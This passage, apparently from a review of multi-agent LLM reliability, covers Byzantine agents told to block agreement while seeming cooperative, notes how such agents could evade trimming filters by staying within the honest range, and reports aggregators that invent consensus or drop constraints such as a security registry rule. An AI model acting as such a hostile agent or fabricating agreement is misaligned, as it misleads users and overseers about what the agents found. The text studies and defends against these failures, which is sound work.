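| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of four | 46.6% |
| Groups of sixteen | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that hostile agents might be present | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that there were none | 75.4% |

A short program would succeed every time, for example by having everyone adopt the lowest starting number. The agents had to find such a rule through conversation, which became harder as the group grew.

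The scoring may also have made the agents look worse. Chen, Ji and colleagues found that agents often converge by averaging, but the average may not be any agent's initial value. The voting prompt asked whether the group had agreed on "a valid initial value", so a group that had settled on an average could have kept voting to continue. Some of the timeouts may therefore have come from groups that had agreed.

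Qwen3-14B's success was 16 points lower when the prompt mentioned possible hostile agents, although none were present. Without the warning, groups also converged in about half the time. Part of the gap may come from reassurance rather than suspicion, because the prompt without the warning also told the agents that everyone was honest and that they should trust each other.

In a second experiment, Berdoz and colleagues added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The Byzantine agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. They could propose any number but had to send the same message to everyone, and they couldn't impersonate other agents or block messages. Even one sharply reduced the success rate. The Byzantine agents mostly caused timeouts, which are failures of liveness, and seldom led the group to stop on a wrong result, which would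 be a failure of safety.

The hostile agents must have caused the timeouts by keeping the honest agents from converging or from recognising that they had converged, because there were too few hostile agents to block a vote to stop. With one hostile agent, the group has nine members and needs six votes to stop, which the eight honest agents can supply. With four, it has twelve members and needs eight votes, so the honest agents can still end the game if they all vote to stop. The hostile side would need a fifth agent to have a veto.

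### Discarding extreme values

Distributed computing has had methods for tolerating Byzantine agents since the 1980s. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether these methods help language models. The basic theorem concerns N agents, B of them Byzantine, who can all send messages to each other. A procedure that guarantees exact agreement exists if and only if

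N ≥ 3B + 1.

A group needs at least four agents to reach agreement despite one Byzantine agent, and at least seven to do so despite two. With only three agents, an honest agent may receive conflicting accounts from the other two of what one told the other, and it can't tell which one is lying.

Under the theorem, a suitable procedure exists, but prompted agents may not follow one. Anand and Pappas asked 15 honest agents, all running the very small model Llama-3.2-3B, to agree on a number between 0 and 50. They then added hostile agents, some pushing for high numbers and others for low ones. The theorem's condition holds for up to seven hostile agents in this setup, but the groups often failed with far fewer.

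The remedy is a trimming filter. Before an honest agent sees the proposals, the program sorts them and removes the f smallest and the f largest, where f is the assumed number of hostile agents. Suppose five honest agents propose 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, and two hostile agents both propose 49. With f = 2, the filter works like this:

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Sorted proposals | 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 49, 49 |
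| Remove the two smallest and two largest | 24, 26, 28 |
| Average before trimming | 31.1 |
| Average after trimming | 26 |

The filter discards two honest proposals along with the hostile ones, but everything left lies within the honest range. The remaining proposals always lie within that range if there are at most f hostile agents. A hostile number above every honest one could survive only if the filter had removed f other numbers at least as large. Those would also have to be hostile, making f + 1 hostile agents, which is more than the limit. The same reasoning applies to a hostile number below every honest one.

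If every agent receives the same seven proposals and adopts the middle one after trimming, they all choose 26 and agree in one round. Anand and Pappas didn't impose a rule of this kind. They filtered the proposals and let the language model choose its next number, which was enough to produce agreement in nearly every run. These are the success rates over ten runs per condition:

| Temperature | Two hostile agents, unfiltered | Two hostile agents, filtered | Four hostile agents, unfiltered | Four hostile agents, filtered |
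|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

More rounds didn't help the unfiltered groups agree. With six hostile agents, which is within the theoretical limit, they failed to agree in all ten runs at each of 10, 20 and 30 rounds.

With only ten runs per condition, the individual percentages are unreliable, but the difference between filtered and unfiltered groups is too consistent to be noise. With f set to six, the filter raised success from 60% to 100% even when there were no hostile agents. Removing the outer values leaves a tight cluster to choose from, which seems to keep honest agents from drifting.

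These hostile agents were easy to filter because they pushed towards the ends of the range and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that an agent proposing numbers within the honest agents' range could evade it. The filter kept working with more than seven hostile agents because the theorem rules out a guarantee against the worst possible attack, and the experiment used a weaker one.

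### Why contradictory statements can't be trimmed

Trimming relies on numbers having an order. An agent that proposes 49 when the others propose 20 to 28 is visibly extreme, and 26 is a reasonable compromise between 24 and 28. "Lemma 2 holds" and "lemma 2 is false" have no such order, and no statement halfway between them could settle whether the proof is valid.

Writing the verdicts as numbers doesn't help. Let 1 mean yes and 0 mean no, and remove the smallest and largest value for each question the three checkers answered:

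| Question | Verdicts of A, B and C | After trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Does lemma 1 hold? | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Does lemma 2 hold? | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Is the proof valid? | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

Trimming leaves only the majority verdicts, so it reproduces the discursive dilemma. Trimming whole replies also fails, because none of the three is more extreme than the others.

One way around this is to filter replies by score. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent estimates how likely the other agents' replies are to be correct. Each agent then discards up to F of the lowest-scoring replies, but only those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. An earlier method relied on agents' self-reported confidence, which a hostile agent can set to the maximum.

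They tested both methods on groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile one. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% under the method based on reported confidence and from 83% to 82% under the new one. On 100 mathematics problems, it fell from 81% to 50% under the confidence-based method and from 81% to 78% under the new one.

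This filter protects good agents from bad ones, but its guarantee is weaker than the numerical filter's. Lee, Yun and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every reply an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring reply from a reliable agent. If the agent misjudges replies, it can score a persuasive error above a correct argument, and the filter then keeps the error. The numerical filter's guarantee doesn't depend on anyone judging which number is right.

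### What changes when one aggregator decides

The number games of Berdoz and colleagues and of Anand and Pappas use small models and simple hostile strategies, so their success rates are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would perform. The games also have no aggregator. The agents are peers, and the group succeeds only if all the honest ones end up with the same number.

A single aggregator removes much of this difficulty. It collects every reply directly and can apply a fixed rule, such as taking the median, even if the agents would never have converged. It also needs fewer honest agents. If the honest agents all give the same answer, a majority vote returns it as long as they outnumber the hostile ones, so 2B + 1 agents are enough when B are hostile. The stricter 3B + 1 condition applies when no trusted party collects the replies. However, no number of honest agents can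 help if the aggregator itself is faulty.

Whether one agent can block the aggregator depends on the consensus rule. If n agents reply and an answer needs m supporters, it takes n − m + 1 agents to block an answer that everyone else supports. With nine agents:

| Consensus rule | Supporters needed | Agents needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 5 | 5 |
| More than two thirds | 7 | 3 |
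| Unanimity | 9 | 1 |

If the honest agents also disagree among themselves, fewer hostile agents are needed to block agreement. A malfunctioning agent can block it too, as with the unreadable replies in Xu and colleagues' prover.

A faulty agent can prolong the discussion without a formal veto. Suppose one juror in Wang and colleagues' system raises a new, plausible objection in every round. The jurors never all agree, and each round brings a new argument rather than repetition, so only the cap on turns ends the discussion. An honest but overcritical checker could have the same effect. *Your Token Is Gone* demonstrates that people can exploit this deliberately, since agents with incompatible acceptance criteria can exhaust a system's budget without ever agreeing.

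### Corrections that are too strong or too late

Feedback from an aggregator or verifier can keep the agents from settling. If the agents continue revising while a claim is being checked, the correction may respond to a position they have already left. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models this with equations from control theory.

In the model, each agent's belief is a number, and its error is the distance from the truth, positive or negative. Two forces act on the error. The other agents pull the belief towards their own, and a verifier pulls it towards the truth. If both forces respond to the state of the group two rounds earlier, each component of the error follows

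eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − β eₜ₋₂.

Here eₜ is the error in round t, and β is the combined strength of the two pulls. Suppose the error has been 10 for several rounds when the correction starts:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with β = 0.3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | −1.1 | −2.3 | −2.6 | −2.3 | −1.6 |
| Error with β = 1 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

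With β = 1, the first correction removes the whole error. But the next two corrections still respond to the old error of 10, so they push the belief far past the truth. Later corrections overshoot even further in the other direction. With β = 0.3, the belief overshoots slightly and then settles. If there were no delay, β = 1 would remove the error in one round without overshooting.

The threshold between settling and growing oscillation follows from a short calculation. Look for solutions in which the error is multiplied by the same factor z in every round. Substituting eₜ = zᵗ into the equation gives

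z³ − z² + β = 0.

This has three solutions for z, some of which may be complex numbers, and complex solutions correspond to oscillation. The error dies away only if all three have a size below 1. At the threshold, a pair of complex solutions has a size of exactly 1. Such a pair solves z² − sz + 1 = 0 for some number s. The three solutions of the cubic multiply to −β and the pair multiplies to 1, so the third solution must be −β. The cubic therefore factors as

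z³ − z² + β = (z² − sz + 1)(z + β).

Multiplying out the right-hand side and comparing the z² terms gives s = 1 + β. Comparing the z terms gives sβ = 1. Together these give

β² + β = 1, so β = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

This threshold is the inverse of the golden ratio. The error fades below it and oscillates more and more widely above it. At the threshold, each full oscillation takes ten rounds.

Longer delays lower the limit on how strong the correction can be. Itkin's general formula for the limit with a delay of τ rounds is 2 sin(π/(4τ + 2)), which gives 1 for one round, 0.618 for two, 0.445 for three and 0.285 for five. However, if faulty agents exert a constant pull away from the truth, the group settles at a wrong value, and a weaker correction leaves it further off.

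The delay in this model is the number of revision rounds before a correction arrives. An aggregator that waits for every checker before asking the agents to revise has no such delay, but each round takes as long as the slowest checker.

Itkin's experiments support the mathematics better than its application to real debates. In one experiment, agents estimated numbers while a program calculated a delayed correction and told them to follow it. With a strength of 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, a combination above the limit, the group's average estimate overshot the truth in both directions in 96–100% of runs for five of the six models and in 58% for the sixth. With no delay, this happened in 0–4% of runs. Because the program imposed the correction rule, the result shows that language models can pass on such oscillations, but not that ordinary verification produces them.

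A larger experiment used a language model as the verifier on 400 factual questions and compared no delay with a delay of five rounds. The results didn't show whether the delay made the share of wrong answers fluctuate more or less, largely because the agents abstained so often. The model behind the 0.618 threshold also applies only to errors that can overshoot, as numerical estimates can. An agent that answers only "valid" or "invalid" might still alternate between the two, but the threshold can't be used to predict when.

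## What happens when the aggregator is made to answer anyway

A designer can prevent many stalls by requiring the aggregator to answer even if the agents disagree. The run then ends, but the replies still contradict each other, so the aggregator has to settle the contradiction, report it or hide it.

The instructions often let the model decide how to handle a contradiction. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the moderator that takes over after a failed debate must finish with "the final answer only and a confidence score from 0 to 100". A low score gives the user a reason to be careful, but the output doesn't show who disagreed or about what. In *MAVEN* (2026), a synthesizer model merges several drafts into a "consensus draft". If the drafts contradict each other, its prompt lets it either state the contradiction or choose the side with stronger evidence.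 If it chooses a side, the "consensus draft" can contradict one of its sources.

An aggregator can take a side without fabricating consensus. In the example of the three checkers, A accepts the proof, while B and C reject it and blame different lemmas. The aggregator could accurately answer, "Two of three checkers reject the proof, for different reasons". It would fabricate consensus if it wrote, "The checkers agree that the proof fails because of a faulty lemma".

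### Agreement on a draft, an answer or a reason

An aggregator can write a coherent compromise that the agents never accepted. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents representing different stakeholders debated ethical dilemmas, and a moderator could propose a synthesis. The moderator wrote a coherent synthesis in 82% of debates, but only 9% of debates ended in full consensus. In another version, the moderator showed its synthesis to the agents. No agent rejected it outright, and at least two thirds agreed in every debate, but no debate reached full consensus because every agent wanted a different change.

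A system that published the synthesis as the group's unanimous view would have been wrong every time. In a later test with an additional vote, however, 35 of the 38 debates that needed this stage ended in full consensus.

Agents can also give the same answer for reasons that can't all be true. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One says the drug stimulates a receptor for adrenaline, another that it blocks a receptor for acetylcholine, and the third that it inhibits the enzyme that breaks acetylcholine down. An aggregator that compares only the final answers doesn't detect this contradiction.

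Wang and Yang measured this in debates among three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B, comparing the reasoning of agents that had chosen the same answer. On a set of medical exam questions, one round of debate cut the share of matched reasoning steps that contradicted each other from 10.4% to 3.5%. But the steps' average similarity in meaning also fell slightly, from 0.801 to 0.787. On a second, more open-ended set of questions, it fell from 0.801 to 0.769.

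The evidence for a fall in contradictions is weaker than it looks. The comparison excludes about 15% of questions because no majority had emerged on them after the debate, and these were probably the hardest ones. Counting every excluded question as fully contradictory would turn the fall into a rise. The change in similarity on the exam questions is also too small to distinguish from chance in the paper's main comparison, although the effect on the open-ended set is clearer.

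### Neglected contradictions in medical systems

In the atropine example, the aggregator could have noticed the conflict by reading the explanations. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often aggregators fail to notice such conflicts. The audit was first posted in October 2025, and a later revision covers 14,400 runs. Six multi-agent systems each answered 100 questions from each of six medical datasets, using four language models per dataset.

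A language model labeled problems in 720 run logs, and two clinicians condensed the labels into ten types of failure. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then followed the 14,400 runs without intervening and judged at fixed steps whether each type had occurred.

In one question, three specialist agents had to identify which group of lymph nodes counts as distant rather than regional in esophageal cancer. All three chose option E, but the correct answer was G, and the agents used incompatible staging definitions. The internal medicine agent described stations 1 to 20 as regional but treated station 1 as nonregional under some frameworks. The radiology agent placed station 1 outside the main drainage area, and the surgery agent added that station 20 was nonregional too. The aggregator wrote that all three agreed and dismissed the differences as terminology.

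The auditor found a neglected contradiction of this kind in 5.48% of runs. The rate was much higher when the aggregator had to write a second or third synthesis:

| Synthesis | Syntheses checked | Contradiction neglected |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 4,802 | 3.4% |
| Second round | 310 | 53.2% |
| Third round | 96 | 69.8% |

In systems that repeat synthesis, a run usually reaches a second round only if the agents didn't accept the first result. The later rows therefore contain the most disputed cases, so the increase doesn't show that repeating synthesis makes an aggregator more likely to neglect contradictions. In these disputed cases, the aggregator tends to keep writing a unified account while the reasons behind it remain incompatible. The rate of neglect also varies by model. On written questions, GPT-5.2 neglected a contradiction in 1.2% of first syntheses, compared with 12.0% for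 the much smaller Qwen-3 8B.

In 5.11% of runs, the final answer overrode a correct minority. One such question asked whether the ventricles in a brain scan were enlarged. The radiology agent correctly answered yes, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents answered no. The aggregator noted the disagreement and the relevance of imaging expertise but still chose the majority's answer. Deferring to the specialist would not reliably solve this, because the auditor also found that 28.76% of runs relied on an agent's title or role without checking the evidence.

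These rates depend on the auditor's judgment. When medical experts reviewed 400 of its verdicts, they rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had reported and found six failures among the 200 cases it had cleared. If those error rates applied to neglected contradictions, the true rate would be about 7%, because three misses per hundred add up across the many runs the auditor cleared. This correction is rough because the 400 verdicts cover all ten types of failure.

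### Constraints that disappear in the merge

An aggregator can also hide a conflict by leaving one side out. In *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated teams working on software and data systems. In 232 tasks, they gave one agent a uniquely labelled piece of information, often a constraint on the work, and tracked how far the label travelled. In some teams, each agent passed its work to the next in a chain. In others, several agents passed their work to a single agent that merged it, as an aggregator does.

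The table shows the average share of the route that the label covered, and how often an agent that received the label failed to pass it on:

| Model | Route covered, chain | Route covered, merging | Dropped per step, chain | Dropped per step, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 76% | 49% | 16% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97% | 82% | 3% | 16% |
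| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 48% | 21% | 40% | 65% |

Mazumder and colleagues then inspected the 90 merging runs in which the label did not get all the way through. In 47 of them, at least one agent had passed the label to the merging agent, but the merging agent left it out of its output. That share ranged from 42% to 61% across models. In most of the other failures, the label either never reached the merging agent or was lost at a later step.

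In one of these runs, an agent reported that all software images had to come from an approved private registry and called this a "Critical Security Constraint". The merging agent wrote a complete deployment file without the restriction. In another, one of three agents specified that the system must keep raw data for 97 days and disguise personal details. The merging agent's plan covered the data pipeline and its performance targets but left out both requirements. Both outputs looked finished, so a user who saw only the result would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

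The search matched only the exact label, so it would also record a loss if the merging agent followed a constraint without copying its name. Mazumder and colleagues also designed each task for a particular layout, so the chains and merging teams worked on different tasks, which weakens the comparison between them. For GPT 4.1 mini, the difference between the two layouts narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058), but all four models lost more in merging teams, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. All four are small or inexpensive, so the loss rates may be lower with the strongest current models.

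Selecting one agent's reply would not have preserved these constraints. Selection worked better than written synthesis in Maryanskyy's experiment, but there every agent had attempted the whole task. If only one agent has information about the registry, choosing another agent's reply discards the restriction.

### Checking the draft against the debate

In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) made the most direct attempt to stop aggregators from inventing agreement. They placed a check called the Active Provenance Gate between the aggregator's draft and the user. They tested it on simulated crisis committees that had to divide a fixed budget, and introduced shocks such as conflicting sensor data to force the agents into deadlock.

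When the debate ends, the system freezes the record, which includes the discussion, the documents the agents retrieved and their private notes. A proposer model, Gemini 3 Flash, drafts a recommendation. Its prompt pushes it towards consensus and gives it no option to report that there is none. An auditor model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checks whether the record supports each sentence of the draft, and the system calculates

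support = supported sentences / all sentences.

If the score is at least 0.95, the system publishes the draft. Otherwise, it returns the unsupported sentences to the proposer with an instruction to remove or neutralize them. If the score is still below 0.95 after three iterations, the system discards the draft and publishes a divergence report listing the unresolved claims and the conflicting sources.

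A draft shorter than 20 sentences meets the threshold only if every sentence is supported. With one unsupported sentence, a 19-sentence draft scores 18/19, or 0.947, and fails.

Masłowski and Chudziak report these results from 90 runs:

| | High conflict | Low conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Average support, first draft | 0.288 | 0.183 |
| Average support, last draft | 0.617 | 0.586 |
| Runs that ended in a divergence report | 75% | 60% |

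Revision more than doubled the average support, but most drafts still failed. The proposer repaired some drafts completely and left the others far below the threshold. Every draft that passed scored at least 0.95, so the rejected drafts must have averaged at most about 0.51 under high conflict and about 0.34 under low conflict. The repaired drafts kept 97.3% of their original length, so the proposer didn't fix them by deleting the difficult parts.

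First drafts had even less support under low conflict than under high conflict, so disagreement between the agents can't be the main reason the proposer wrote unsupported sentences. The name "divergence report" is also misleading, because the gate measures whether the record supports the text, and a badly written draft can fail even when the committee largely agrees. In some of the 60%, the system may have reported a deadlock to the user when the problem was the draft.

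The gate can catch an invented agreement but not a missing constraint like the registry rule, because it scores only the sentences in the draft. If an aggregator leaves out B's objection to lemma 2 and the record supports everything it does write, the draft still scores 1.0. The gate also checks the draft only against the debate, so an agent's false statement can count as support.

### Weak auditors and failed corrections

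The check's reliability depends on which model does the auditing. When Masłowski and Chudziak used Gemini 3 Flash as both proposer and auditor, the auditor wrongly approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same texts an average score of 0.300 and rejected 63.3% of the outputs that tried to reconcile incompatible positions. This is a large improvement, but the stronger auditor still let more than a third through.

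More attempts don't help when a draft can't be repaired. According to the system's logs, runs that failed after two correction hints usually began to oscillate, and further retries wasted computation. The proposer had to write a consensus that the record did not contain, so removing one unsupported sentence may have led it to write another. Masłowski and Chudziak did not test the obvious alternative of letting the proposer report in its first draft that the committee disagrees, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement requires a gate and how much a better prompt would achieve.

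The increase in support is also partly circular, because the auditor whose objections guided the revisions also scored them. No human readers checked which sentences the record supported, so the proposer may have learned to satisfy the auditor rather than to be accurate. The conflicts were simulated and written into the scenarios, so the rates are a poor guide to how often real committees of agents would deadlock.

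Masłowski and Chudziak asked 33 people, mostly students and graduates in technical fields, to compare the gate's output with the ungated summary. Two thirds found the ungated summary more fluent and diplomatic. But in the high-conflict scenario, 75.8% judged the gate's divergence report more faithful to the evidence. Average trust in the report was 3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the summary's invented compromise. In a second scenario, about sharing out energy, trust in the two versions was similar.

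The participants could see that the compromise was invented because they had the raw debate in front of them. The study therefore suggests that people prefer an honest report when they can compare it with the record, but it doesn't show that a user who receives only a fluent summary would notice a fabricated consensus.

### The price of a stricter rule

A stricter gate lets through less invented agreement but produces more non-answers. Masłowski and Chudziak tried thresholds of 0.77, 0.95 and 0.99 and chose 0.95 as a practical compromise, after only ten runs at each setting. The right threshold also depends on what the system measures, because a gate that relies on a poor signal can withhold many good answers while catching few bad ones.

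*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* shows how much the signal matters. In this study, three agents voted on medical questions, read a report that combined their analyses, and voted again. Suppose the system withholds its answer and refers the question to a clinician whenever the vote isn't unanimous. The ranges cover three models and two datasets:

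| Vote that decides | Answers withheld | Fall in the error rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agents read the report | 10–59% | 3.3–15.2 points |
| After the agents read the report | 3–35% | 1.2–4.6 points |

The second vote left fewer non-answers, but many agents had simply joined the majority. On the American exam questions, a unanimous second vote was right in 81–94% of cases if the first vote had also been unanimous, and in only 58–63% if the first vote had been two to one. An aggregator that reports only the second vote shows the user "all agents agree" in both cases. Unanimity became a less reliable sign of a correct answer just as clearly when the agents read each other's full analyses instead of the combined report, so the report was not the main cause.

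A system can also use probabilities to decide when to withhold an answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system averages the agents' probabilities for each one. It keeps every option whose average is above a threshold and acts only if exactly one remains. For example, if the averages are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 and the threshold is 0.2, two options remain and the question goes to a person. The system uses earlier questions with known answers to set the threshold so that the correct option is kept at least 95% of the time.

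The comparison system stopped as soon as the agents agreed and never referred a question to anyone. It was wrong on up to 32.1% of questions, depending on the subject. After the final round of debate, the probability rule declined to act in 81.9% of the 586 cases where the agents had agreed on a wrong answer. When it settled on one option before the final round, that option was right 90.0–96.8% of the time, mainly because the rule had set the difficult questions aside. Simpler cut-offs on the averaged probabilities caught about as many errors. The 95% guarantee applies to the set of remaining options, so it doesn't mean that a single remaining answer is right 95% of the time.

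### When no answer is the better result

Whether the system should withhold an answer depends on the harm that each outcome does. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, W the harm from a wrong answer and D the harm from delay. Answering causes an average harm of (1 − p)W, so it is better to withhold the answer if

(1 − p)W > D, or equivalently p < 1 − D/W.

On the medical questions where the agents first split two to one and then became unanimous, their answers were right about 60% of the time. The system should therefore refer such a question to a clinician if the delay would do less than 40% as much harm as a wrong answer. If the agents agreed from the start and are right 90% of the time, referral makes sense only if the delay would do less than 10% as much harm as a wrong answer.

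For a mathematical proof, waiting usually does little harm, while a false certificate can mislead everyone who builds on the result. A strict rule suits this case even if it leaves most disputed proofs undecided. In an emergency, D can grow by the minute and soon exceed the expected harm of a mistake. A system that keeps redrafting and ends with a divergence report may do more damage than one that gives its best guess at once. Non-answers also take up people's time. If three quarters of runs end without an answer, as they did under high conflict in Masłowski and Chudziak's simulation, people still have to make most of the decisions.

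The calculation works only if the user has a realistic idea of p. If the aggregator fabricates a consensus, the user may treat an answer that is 60% likely to be right as nearly certain. An aggregator under time pressure can still give a provisional recommendation and add who disagreed and why. For the three checkers, it could write "Provisionally treat the proof as invalid: B rejects lemma 2, C rejects lemma 1, and A accepts both". This takes no longer to produce than a fabricated consensus, and it shows the user which two lemmas to check first.

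## How a stall or a hidden contradiction is detected

A stalled aggregator may leave the user with a blank output, and a fluent output may hide a contradiction between the agents. Besides the output, an operator can check the agents' replies, the aggregator's reasoning trace and the log of the whole run.

### Checking the output

The cheapest check is a short program that reads the final output together with the stop reason, a label that many model providers attach to each reply. The label shows whether the model finished or ran into its token limit. With both, the program can separate cases that look much the same to a user:

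| What the program finds | What it should log |
|---|---|
| No answer, and the call reached its token or time limit | Stall |
| A finished reply that the program can't parse | Format error |
| An error code, or no reply at all | Crash or lost message |
| A placeholder such as "pending" | Unfinished run, cause unknown |
| "No verdict", with a reason | Abstention |

These cases need different responses. A larger budget might let a stalled run finish, and a more tolerant parser might recover a badly formatted answer. When the aggregator abstains, someone needs to look at the dispute. If the log records all these cases as "no answer" and the system retries automatically, it will rerun abstentions until one happens to produce a verdict, which defeats the purpose of abstaining.

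Format errors can outnumber the other cases. *MASLab* (2025) examined the failures of AgentVerse, a system in which a model first recruits a team of agents and has to list them in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter model, formatting problems left the system without a final answer in 52.9% of its failures on MMLU-Pro and 57.4% on the MATH benchmark. The researchers picked out this case for study as an outlier, so most systems probably do better.

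The program can easily detect that a run stopped because it ran out of budget, but not what used the budget up. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 production incidents that includes runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries. Any of these can end in the same blank output.

Placeholders can be misleading too. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) describes a sales coordinator that filed a case as "PENDING" because four other agents "did not issue records", although one of the four had never received a message from it. The paper also points out that current systems for communication between agents cannot tell a request that is still in progress from a deadlock.

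### Comparing claims in pairs

To find a contradiction hidden by a fluent answer, a program can split the agents' replies into separate claims and compare them in pairs. A model classifies whether the first claim in each pair entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither, a task called natural language inference. *SummaC* (2021) used it to check summaries by comparing every sentence of a document with every sentence of its summary.

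The agents' replies form a single pool, in which n claims make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The three proof checkers gave nine judgments, but these contain only six different claims, which make 15 pairs. If the model knows that the proof is valid exactly when both lemmas hold, it should find five contradictions:

| Claim | Made by | Contradicting claim | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma 1 holds | A, B | Lemma 1 is false | C |
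| Lemma 2 holds | A, C | Lemma 2 is false | B |
| The proof is valid | A | The proof is invalid | B, C |
| The proof is valid | A | Lemma 1 is false | C |
| The proof is valid | A | Lemma 2 is false | B |

The last two pairs look consistent without the rule that connects the lemmas to the proof, so the program has to give the model that rule with every comparison.

The order of the claims can also affect the result. If one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first, but in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) about one in ten contradictions between mathematical sentences failed this test. Comparing each pair in both orders exposes such unreliable verdicts but doubles the number of comparisons.

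### Contradictions that no pair contains

Suppose the aggregator adopts the majority verdicts and drafts "Both lemmas hold, but the proof is invalid". The draft contains three claims, so there are three pairs to check:

| Pair | Can both be true? |
|---|---|
| Lemma 1 holds, lemma 2 holds | Yes |
| Lemma 1 holds, the proof is invalid | Yes, if lemma 2 is false |
| Lemma 2 holds, the proof is invalid | Yes, if lemma 1 is false |

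Each pair of claims passes the pairwise check, but the three claims can't all be true. The check therefore detects the disagreement between the agents but not the contradiction that the aggregator created by counting their votes.

Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give a similar example about a train. It arrives at either 8 or 9, it doesn't arrive at 8, and it doesn't arrive at 9. They had GPT-4o judge sets of statements in two ways, pair by pair and all at once. The scores are macro-F1, an average of how well the model recognized consistent and inconsistent sets, where 1 is perfect:

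| Test set | Pair by pair | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers about pictures | 0.566 | 0.926 |
| Logically connected sentences | 0.493 | 0.710 |

In the first test set, every inconsistent set contains at least one contradictory pair, so a perfect pairwise checker would have found them all. The pairwise method scored badly because it called too many sets inconsistent. A single mistaken verdict is enough to condemn a whole set, and larger sets offer more chances for a mistake. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm among m compatible pairs is

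1 − 0.99ᵐ.

Ten of the proof checkers' 15 pairs are compatible, which gives a probability of about 10%. A consistent set of 30 claims has 435 compatible pairs, which raises the probability to almost 99%.

Song and colleagues also trained a small model to score whole sets. It reached 0.969 and 0.941 after training on both kinds of data, but after training on only one kind, it scored around 0.5 or lower on the other. A designer would probably have to retrain it before using it on mathematical proofs.

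A larger group of claims can also be contradictory without containing a smaller contradiction. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that pairwise checks can fail for such groups and describes a case in which the contradiction depends on every claim. For example, suppose 30 on-off switches form a ring, and for each neighboring pair, one claim states whether their settings are the same or different. Going around the ring must lead back to the original setting, so the claims can all be true only if the number of "different" claims is even. If that number is odd, the full set is contradictory, but removing any one claim makes the rest consistent, so checking even 29 claims at a time would find nothing wrong.

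A model can also miss a contradiction when it reads all the statements at once. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the positions of fictional places and asked them either to infer a relation or to report that the statements were inconsistent. GPT-4o reported the inconsistency in 15% of 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%. The last two are trained to reason, which seems to help a lot, though unevenly.

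### Finding the claims that conflict

A model may detect that something is wrong without being able to say what. He et al. gave models sets of about 28 factual claims with two to six planted contradictions and asked for the largest consistent subset. The models often deleted far too many claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 61.7% of the claims it should have kept, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57.4%.

Their own method, QXR, asks the model only whether a given group of claims is consistent, and uses the answers to search for the conflict. Suppose there are eight claims, and claims 2, 3 and 7 can't all be true. The program splits the set into claims 1–4 and claims 5–8. Each half is consistent on its own, so the conflict must involve claims from both. The program includes claims 1–4 in every check while it narrows the second half down to claim 7, then includes claim 7 in every check while it narrows the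 first half down to claims 2 and 3. It then removes one of the three and checks the remaining seven claims together.

For a conflict among k of N claims, the number of calls the search makes is roughly proportional to k log N, so it needs relatively few calls if the conflict is small. With QXR, Sonnet 4.5 kept 95.7% of the valid claims and Opus 4.6 kept 96.8%. On a second test set with simpler conflicts, Opus 4.6 scored 98.4% without QXR and 95.8% with it. The planted contradictions in the first test set each involved only two claims, so the large gains there don't show how well the method finds conflicts among three or more.

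Removing a claim restores consistency, but the removed claim may be the true one. He et al. warn that automatic repair can suppress valid minority evidence. An aggregator may be safer keeping all the claims and reporting the conflict that the search found.

### Predicting a loop from the model's internal state

Comparing claims doesn't help if the aggregator never finishes its trace. A program can stop a trace once the text starts repeating, but by then the model has wasted many tokens. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the repetition before it began.

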